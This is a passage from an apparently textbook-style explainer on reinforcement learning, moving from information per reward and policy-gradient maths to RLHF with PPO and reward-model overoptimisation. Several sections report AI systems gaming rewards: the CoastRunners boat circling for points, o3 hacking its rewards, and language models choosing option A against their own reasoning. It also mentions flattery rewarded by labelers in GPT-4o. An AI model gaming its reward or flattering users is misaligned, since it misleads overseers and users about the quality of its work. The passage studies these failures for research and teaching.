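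A grade can't generally be more informative than a label, because anyone who has the label can work out the grade. These formulas make the grade look more informative when the pass rate is above one half, because the first measures the surprise of one particular label and the second averages over both possible grades. The comparison is sound at low pass rates, where it matters most.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, reaches a similar conclusion from the update itself. The update is the slope of the log-probability of the whole attempt, multiplied by the advantage. Only the advantage depends on the grader, since the slope is determined by the network and what it sampled. One attempt can therefore reveal at most as much about the grader's standard as the advantage contains, which is about one bit for a right-or-wrong grade, regardless of the attempt's length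 or the model's size. Supervised learning gets a label for every token, and the company puts the typical loss on language-model data at around one bit per token. For attempts thousands of tokens long, it estimates that reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousand times less information per token.

Rewards provide little information in total. In one of the company's experiments, a language model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits for the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards.

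If reward provides so little information, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original network and trains a small add-on. In reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters, an add-on with 3 million parameters reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole network. In supervised training on larger datasets, small add-ons fell behind full training, apparently once they ran out of capacity. Both results fit the estimate, but a small add-on might be enough for reinforcement learning for another reason, which is that this training mostly strengthens abilities the model already has.

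A policy gradient learns at most one bit per attempt, and it learns nothing if the policy never earns a reward. Thinking Machines adds that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more, for example by training the network to predict what it will observe as well as what will earn reward. The bits also differ in value. The *Dwarkesh Podcast* essay points out that much of what a network learns in pretraining is only indirectly relevant to useful tasks, while a reward can measure success at the task itself.

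### Handwritten digits without labels

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, compared training on labels with training on rewards using MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. A small two-layer network took each image as input and sampled a digit from 0 to 9. In the reward-only version, the network received a reward of 1 if the digit was right and 0 otherwise, and was never given the label. Osband also trained the same network on the labels with cross-entropy, using the same Adam optimizer and batches of 100 images. He repeated the runs with 100 random seeds.

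The network trained on labels learned faster than the one trained on reward alone. To test whether noisy updates explained the whole difference, Osband let the reward-only network sample up to 100 answers per image, tried four baselines, and also computed the exact policy gradient from the hidden labels. Taking more samples reduced the error towards the level reached with the exact gradient, but no further. That was still a higher error than supervised training reached, so removing all the noise would not close the gap.

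The factor of 0.245 from the worked example explains this. For one photograph, multiplying every slope by the chance of success shortens the step without changing its direction, so a larger learning rate could make up for it. But a batch contains many images, each with its own factor. The table gives the slope for the right answer's logit at three levels of success.

| Chance of the right answer | Supervised slope | Expected slope from reward |
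| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

When the network trains on labels, an image it gets right 1% of the time contributes 99 times as much to the update as one it gets right 99% of the time. Training on rewards makes the two contributions equal. This changes the direction of the combined update, so no single learning rate can correct the difference. Easy images also improve early and then contribute more to the next update, while hard images improve later.

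Osband's remedy multiplies each sample's update by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the advantage times the surprise, where surprise is minus the log-probability of the sampled answer. This preserves most of the update for an unlikely success and removes most of it for an unlikely failure. With no baseline, the multiplier is 0.8 for a success that had a probability of 0.245 and 0.5 for one that had a probability of 0.99. On MNIST, the method closed roughly half of the gap to supervised training. It also beat standard methods at teaching a small language-model-style network to reverse sequences, by more on harder versions of the task. Osband leaves open whether the benefit carries over to large language models.

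A more direct correction is to divide the reward gradient by the probability of success. In the worked example, dividing −0.163, 0.185 and −0.022 by 0.245 gives back the supervised slopes. The result is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of success, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes that logarithm as the objective for tasks with right-or-wrong grades. However, the probability of success is unknown and has to be estimated from samples.

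*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that relates the two objectives. Let pass@k be the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The gradient of log success is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. For the photograph, that term gives 24% of the supervised slope, and the first four together give 67%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* includes more of the later terms as the network makes more attempts per question, and would match the log objective exactly with unlimited attempts. If every attempt fails, the method has no success to give extra weight to.

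### One reward for many actions

So far each reward has followed a single answer. Suppose instead that the network labels ten photographs in a row, each with a 24.5% chance of success, and the grader reports only the total number right. The average total is 2.45, so if the network gets four right in one attempt, the advantage is 1.55. Williams's version of REINFORCE for such tasks adds up the slopes of all ten log-probabilities and multiplies the sum by the advantage. The update pushes up the probabilities of all ten sampled answers, including the six wrong ones.

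Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward. Averaged over many attempts, the method solves it, because a right answer adds 1 to the total and a wrong one adds nothing. But in a single attempt, the other nine answers typically move the total up or down by about 1.3, which is more than the 1 that any one answer can add. Williams reported that this version was especially slow, and attributed this to "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". A language model that gets one grade for several thousand tokens has the same problem on a larger scale.

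If the grader gives a reward after each photograph, training can leave the first six rewards out of the update for the seventh answer. That answer cannot affect those rewards, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the average update. Many systems also train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward still to come from each situation. This prediction serves as a baseline for the next action, so the action gets credit if the rewards that follow exceed the prediction.

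Another common way to reduce noise is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action counts for 37% of its value. The usual objective then discounts each reward by its distance from the start of the attempt. Differentiating this objective gives an update in which γ shrinks rewards that come long after an action, and also shrinks the whole update for actions that come late in the attempt. Most implementations leave out the second effect, which at γ = 0.99 would cut the update for the 500th action to less than 1% of its size.

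In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two decisions. If the policy chooses option A at the first, it reaches the second, where choosing A again earns a reward of 1. Everything else earns 0. A separate parameter controls the probability of choosing A at each decision.

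When γ is less than 1, the update is not the gradient of any function of the two parameters. If it were, the function would act as a height, the update would always point straight uphill, and the total climb between two points would be the same by every route. Suppose both probabilities rise from near 0 to near 1. Raising the first probability before the second gives a total climb of 1. Raising the second before the first gives γ, because the update for the first decision discounts a reward that is one step away. With γ = 0.9, the end point would have to be both 1 and 0.9 higher than the start, which is impossible. Nota and Thomas's formal proof uses an equivalent check at each point, comparing how each parameter's slope changes when the other parameter moves. The two rates must be equal for any smooth function, and here they are equal only if γ is 1.

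They also built a task in which the shortened update leads to the worst possible policy. The policy chooses between A and B twice, using one shared parameter, so the probability of A is the same both times. At the first choice, A earns 1 and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 and later brings 100, while B earns 2 and later loses 100. Always choosing A is best whether one counts only the first reward or all of them. But with γ = 0, each part of the update depends only on the immediate reward. If p is the probability of A, the first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) and the second −4p(1 − p). The sum is always negative, so training moves the policy towards always choosing B, for a total of −99 instead of 99. Setting γ = 0 keeps the example simple, but similar examples exist for values such as 0.99 if the task is long enough.

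Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO, which developers later used to train language models. All eight left out the second discount, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them acknowledged the omission. The proof doesn't apply directly to each complete algorithm, since some reuse old data or add other terms to the update. It also doesn't apply to single-answer tasks, such as the animal classifier, or to any task without discounting. Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why the algorithms have worked well in practice.

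This result means that an engineer who writes down a discounted objective and runs the usual update cannot rely on training to increase that objective, even with a perfect grader and no noise. Predicting what a network will learn from reward over many steps requires examining the update as well as the score.

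## Two game-playing agents that did not learn what was wanted

An agent can learn something nobody wanted even when the update works exactly as intended. Two experiments with video games became the standard examples. In the boat race CoastRunners, the reward was wrong because the agent earned it for something other than finishing the race. The platform game CoinRun rewarded the right thing, but two different habits earned that reward equally well in every training level.

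### A boat race that paid for hitting targets

In the game CoastRunners, the player steers a boat around a course, and most people would think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the score goes up when the boat hits targets along the route, and doesn't measure progress around the course. Engineers at OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

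OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could steer in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

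The formula for the expected slope shows how a learner can end up there. Suppose it chooses between crashing (probability 0.665, reward 0), finishing the race (probability 0.245, reward 1) and circling for targets (probability 0.090, reward 1.2). The designer wants the boat to finish. The average reward is 0.353, and multiplying each probability by the reward minus this average gives slopes of −0.235 for crashing, 0.158 for finishing and 0.076 for circling. Circling earns the most reward, but the update strengthens finishing more because the learner samples it almost three times as often.

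The table continues exact gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1.

| Updates | Crash | Finish | Circle | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

As crashing becomes rare, the average reward approaches 1, the reward for finishing. After about 22 updates the average passes 1, so finishing is worse than average and its logit starts to fall. Circling still beats the average by about 0.2 then, so it keeps becoming more likely, and it overtakes finishing after about 44 updates. A designer who checked after 20 updates would see that the boat usually finished and that the average reward was still rising, and might well conclude that the reward function was fine.

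The designer's wish is not a term in the update, so nothing slows the change when finishing starts to lose ground.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that exact gradient ascent on a single choice like this one always converges to the option with the highest reward. Their proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4. Dividing the three rewards here by 1.2 brings them into that range without changing their order. Convergence can be slow if the best option starts with a low probability. In one of their examples, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, ascent converges quickly from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but takes much longer from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, where the second-best option starts out more likely than the best. Real training also estimates the gradient from samples, so a learner may by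 chance settle on finishing or never discover the lagoon.

### When a substitute reward is safe

Designers often can't compute the thing they care about, so they reward a proxy, a measurable substitute such as the CoastRunners score. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal basis by comparing the proxy with a "true" reward that scores exactly what the designers want. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that:

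expected proxy reward of B > expected proxy reward of A

expected true reward of B < expected true reward of A

In other words, switching from some policy A to another policy B raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no two policies under consideration fit this description, the proxy is unhackable. In the boat example, A could be "always finish" and B "always circle".

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1, but the designer rewards only the attic. This proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, even though cleaning those two is truly worth twice as much. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no plan can earn more proxy reward than another but less true reward.

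Ignoring differences in value can be just as risky. Suppose the designer's proxy gives a reward of 1 for every room, while the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. This is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5. It isn't obvious from looking at a proxy whether it is safe.

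So far the robot has had only eight possible plans, one for each combination of rooms. A policy trained by gradient ascent instead cleans each room with some probability, which can change by any small amount. This makes the proxy that omitted only the kitchen hackable, although it was safe for the eight fixed plans. Suppose the robot cleans each room with a probability of one half. If the attic's probability rises by 0.1 and the kitchen's falls by 0.2, the expected proxy reward rises by 0.1 but the expected true reward falls by 0.1.

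Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected score. This is because a policy's expected reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there. If training can change those frequencies freely, then except in those two cases, some small change will raise one expected reward and lower the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the argument using gradients. It shows that if changing the policy in some direction raises one expected reward and lowers the other, the two rewards rank some pair of nearby policies in opposite orders.

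Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward, a finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof also needs the policies' action frequencies not to all lie on a single line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* supplies. On a line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in reverse or make them all equal, so a proxy can't partly agree with the true reward.

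These results show that hacking is possible, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Suppose the cleaning robot has a separate parameter for its probability of cleaning each room. The proxy reward leaves out the kitchen, so its slope with respect to the kitchen's parameter is zero. Gradient ascent would leave that parameter unchanged while improving the other rooms, and the true reward would rise. The harm comes when cleaning one room prevents the robot from cleaning another, for example because the battery lasts for only one room.

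Skalse and colleagues also describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward even if training would never find them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) agrees that the definition is too strict, and argues that a definition of reward hacking should also separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal.

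Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who do use rewards must restrict the possible policies or limit the optimisation to prevent hacking. Stopping the boat's training after 20 updates would limit the optimisation, but it is hard to know when to stop because the average reward in the table rises throughout. Skalse and colleagues also recommend testing a trained policy before deploying it, instead of trusting the reward it earned.

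### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun's reward was identical to the true reward, and so unhackable by definition, but the agent still learned the wrong thing.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with varied layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

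An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its results need to be compared with those of a policy that ignores the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected 59.13% of them, while a policy that only moved right, with random jumps, collected 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a cleaner test by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as it did when the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues' own agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may have influenced that agent slightly.

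This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent in new conditions keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it behaves as though it had a different goal. This differs from an agent that simply stops working. Shah and colleagues give an example of each, using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still. Shah and colleagues also count the pneumonia classifier that used the hospital as a clue as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

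The failures in CoastRunners and CoinRun differ in whether the agent was earning reward while it behaved badly. The CoastRunners boat earned more than human players by circling, so a designer could have fixed the problem by changing what the game rewarded. The CoinRun agent was missing its reward, so the designers had nothing to correct in the reward.

The agent's behaviour in the training levels also fits descriptions other than "run right". For instance, it might have been heading for the wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time. Yet the critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, with no clear difference when a coin was visible. So one training run with a correct reward produced a policy that ran right and a critic that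 assigned high value to being next to the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin.

### Changing the levels instead of the reward

If the coin is always on the right, "reach the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward, so the gradient can't favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomising more reduced it further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent could then find it anywhere in a test level.

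It is a little surprising that altering 2% of the levels was enough. Suppose an agent that runs right gets the coin in every ordinary level and in half of the altered ones. Its average reward is 9.9, compared with 10 for an agent that always reaches the coin, so a difference of only 0.1 has to train the agent to seek the coin.

That won't always be enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then spread the cheese over a larger and larger area around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

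*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Training never finds a perfect policy, only one whose average reward is within some margin of the best. If informative levels make up a smaller share of training than that margin (with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1), a policy that pursues the wrong goal on every level can still fall within the margin.

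Their remedy is to keep training on the levels where the current policy has the most regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, those are the levels with the cheese far from the corner, so training concentrates on them until the agent learns to find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within a given margin of the best on this objective is within the same margin of the best on any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, practical versions of the method were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, though they sometimes failed too. The method needs a way to generate the informative levels and a reward that remains correct in them. CoinRun provides both, but a designer may lack them for situations they haven't thought of.

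Armstrong and colleagues, working with the company Aligned AI, had a person identify the intended goal instead. Their system used unscored levels with moved coins to generate two candidate goals, roughly "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", and the person picked the correct one, which provided a single bit of information. After further training on that goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins, a clear improvement that still left more than a quarter uncollected. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

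### Equally rewarded habits in language models

When two habits earn the same reward, the reward alone can't determine which one a network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever is easier or is rewarded more often along the way. The starting point also matters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that mixes several fixed policies and adjusts only their softmax weights. Exact gradient ascent removes every policy that earns less than the maximum. Among policies tied for the maximum, it favours the one that started with the larger weight, as it favoured "cat" over an equally rewarded "dog" in the animal classifier.

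To show how much this can matter, Barzdukas and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model to answer as one of two personas, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A made the model answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Only the label differed, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. The researchers built this failure in on purpose, so the experiment shows that it can happen, but not how often it does.

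Both failures still occur in language models. Recent models such as OpenAI's o3 have hacked their rewards, and others have learned the equivalent of running right. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions where the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it equally well by solving the problem or by choosing A. They compared these models with others trained on the same questions with the answer options shuffled, and tested both groups on new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

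When the position of the correct answer was shuffled in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A for 33% of them. When the correct answer was always A in training, the model got 26% right, about the same as guessing, and chose A 99% of the time. The effect varied a lot between models, and the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Training began with a stage in which the models gave only a letter, without reasoning, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

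Some models still worked out the right number but then chose A. Another language model, acting as judge, found this in 66% of the answers from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found it in only 19%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The grader had scored only the chosen letter, so the reward did not depend on whether the letter agreed with the reasoning.

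Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with the options shuffled, much as Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin. Some models recovered almost completely, but others kept choosing A too often, especially outside mathematics. On a test of only 50 questions in subjects such as biology and management, two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A about 84% of the time.

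## InstructGPT: training on human preferences

In the examples so far, a program could compute the reward by counting targets or checking an answer against an answer key. No program can compute whether a letter of complaint is well written, or whether an explanation suits a seven-year-old. But people can usually say which of two attempts they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a reward.

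OpenAI used this method to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, and writing exercises on the web are often followed by more exercises. When asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three steps of further training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

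### Demonstrations and comparisons

In the first step, about 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these demonstrations, using the supervised loss described earlier. The loss on demonstrations kept out of training was lowest after one pass through the data, but people preferred answers from models trained for longer, so the researchers made 16 passes.

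In the second step, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model wrote most of the answers. A ranking gives 6 pairwise comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine.

The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. It was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a new output layer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects its numbers to the labelers' choices:

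probability that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

This is the softmax formula with two options. If the rewards are equal, it gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The loss is the same cross-entropy used for the animal classifier, with the labeler's choice as the label.

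Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, but the labeler prefers A. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.269, so the loss is 1.313. The slope of the log-probability is 0.731 for A's reward and −0.731 for B's. If the rewards were parameters, one step with a learning rate of 1 would change them to 0.731 and 0.269, raising the probability of the labeler's choice to 0.614.

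The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

The formula also makes the reward a measure of how reliably people choose one answer over another. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a tidier layout, that layout earns a large reward. If an answer contains a serious error that labelers don't notice, the error doesn't lower the reward. People may also prefer answers that flatter them, which became a problem for OpenAI with GPT-4o in 2025.

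InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, almost as well as another labeler might have.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the third step, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model graded each answer. This step needed no new human labels, and the researchers ran it for 256,000 rollouts.

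They used an algorithm called PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). REINFORCE makes one update from each set of samples. PPO makes several, so that after the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. For InstructGPT, each batch of 512 answers supplied eight updates. PPO keeps track of the change with a ratio, the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The objective for one token is:

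the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio is the same ratio, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2 in InstructGPT. When the ratio is 1, the slope is the advantage times the slope of the token's log-probability, as in REINFORCE.

Clipping matters only once the ratio has moved far enough from 1. Suppose a token started with a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage. The objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the token then stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the contribution stops once the probability falls to 0.08. Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms lets training correct mistakes. If updates for other tokens have cut the probability of the token with the positive advantage to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller, and its gradient still raises the probability.

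Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the latest batch, but not how far it moves over all of training. A token whose probability grows by a fifth in every batch goes from 0.01 to about 0.06 in ten batches. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a model with 2.8 billion parameters kept drifting even with clipping limits as tight as 0.9999 and 1.0001, and its answers eventually got worse. Those runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

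### The KL penalty

InstructGPT's training did have such a penalty. It charged the policy for making an answer more likely than the fine-tuned model, which served as the reference:

reward after penalty = reward − β × log(new probability / reference probability)

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

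The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives along with the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.7 and the second gets 0.3 × e = 0.815. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54. With β = 0.25, the second answer's weight is 0.3 × e⁴ = 16.4, and the probabilities become 0.04 and 0.96.

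Training stops at these values because both answers then earn the same reward after the penalty. With β = 1, the first earns 0 − log(0.462/0.7) = 0.416 and the second earns 1 − log(0.538/0.3) = 0.416. As earlier sections showed, the expected slope for an option is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Here that difference is zero for both answers, so both expected slopes are zero.

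Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. With this value, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the formula multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. This is somewhat less extreme than it sounds, because a particular answer of a few hundred tokens can start with a probability far below 1 in 10²¹. Still, the formula boosts answers that the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

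### What the labelers got

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

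The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning run took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

Reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests. Raising β didn't fully fix this and considerably reduced the reward. Mixing in updates from ordinary pretraining text worked better, and the released InstructGPT models were trained this way.

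Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults are consistent with the instructions its labelers received. The researchers had asked them to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that the result could not be predicted accurately, and listed the size, weight and density of the cannonball among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers tended to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference.

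The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The trained model generally followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers knew this behavior wasn't what they ultimately wanted, but it was consistent with the comparisons they had collected.

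### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model can also make mistakes that no labeler would make, especially about kinds of answers that were rare in the comparisons. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example. A language model writes a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This reward model looks useful on the language model's usual output, because it scores the good answer above the mediocre one and the bad one rarely appears.

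Applying the exact formula for the KL penalty to this example, with lower and lower values of β, gives the following table.

| β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.617 | 0.861 |
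| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

At first the true quality rises, as good answers replace mediocre ones. Then the bad answer takes over, and quality ends up well below where it started, even though the average reward rises in every row. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in real language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised a policy against each of the smaller models. The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted this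 formula:

true reward = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d. In the example, lowering b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a d of 4.5.

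Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the parameters unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers. For this method, the formula is d × (a − b × d). They chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. So selecting hard enough by a flawed score can cause overoptimisation even without gradient updates.

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If a score equals true quality plus independent noise with the same spread, and both follow a bell curve, then choosing answers that score 2 points higher gives a true gain of 1 point, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, longer answers might always have been better in the training data, so the reward model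 favours length even where it no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

In their experiments, adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. With or without the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

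Overoptimisation in RLHF depends on whether the reward model's errors favour answers that optimisation can reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, and that other kinds of error can produce other curves, including a steady rise. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore seems slightly too strong when it calls overoptimisation unavoidable because the reward comes from a learned model.

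More comparisons raise the gold score, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

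### Direct preference optimisation

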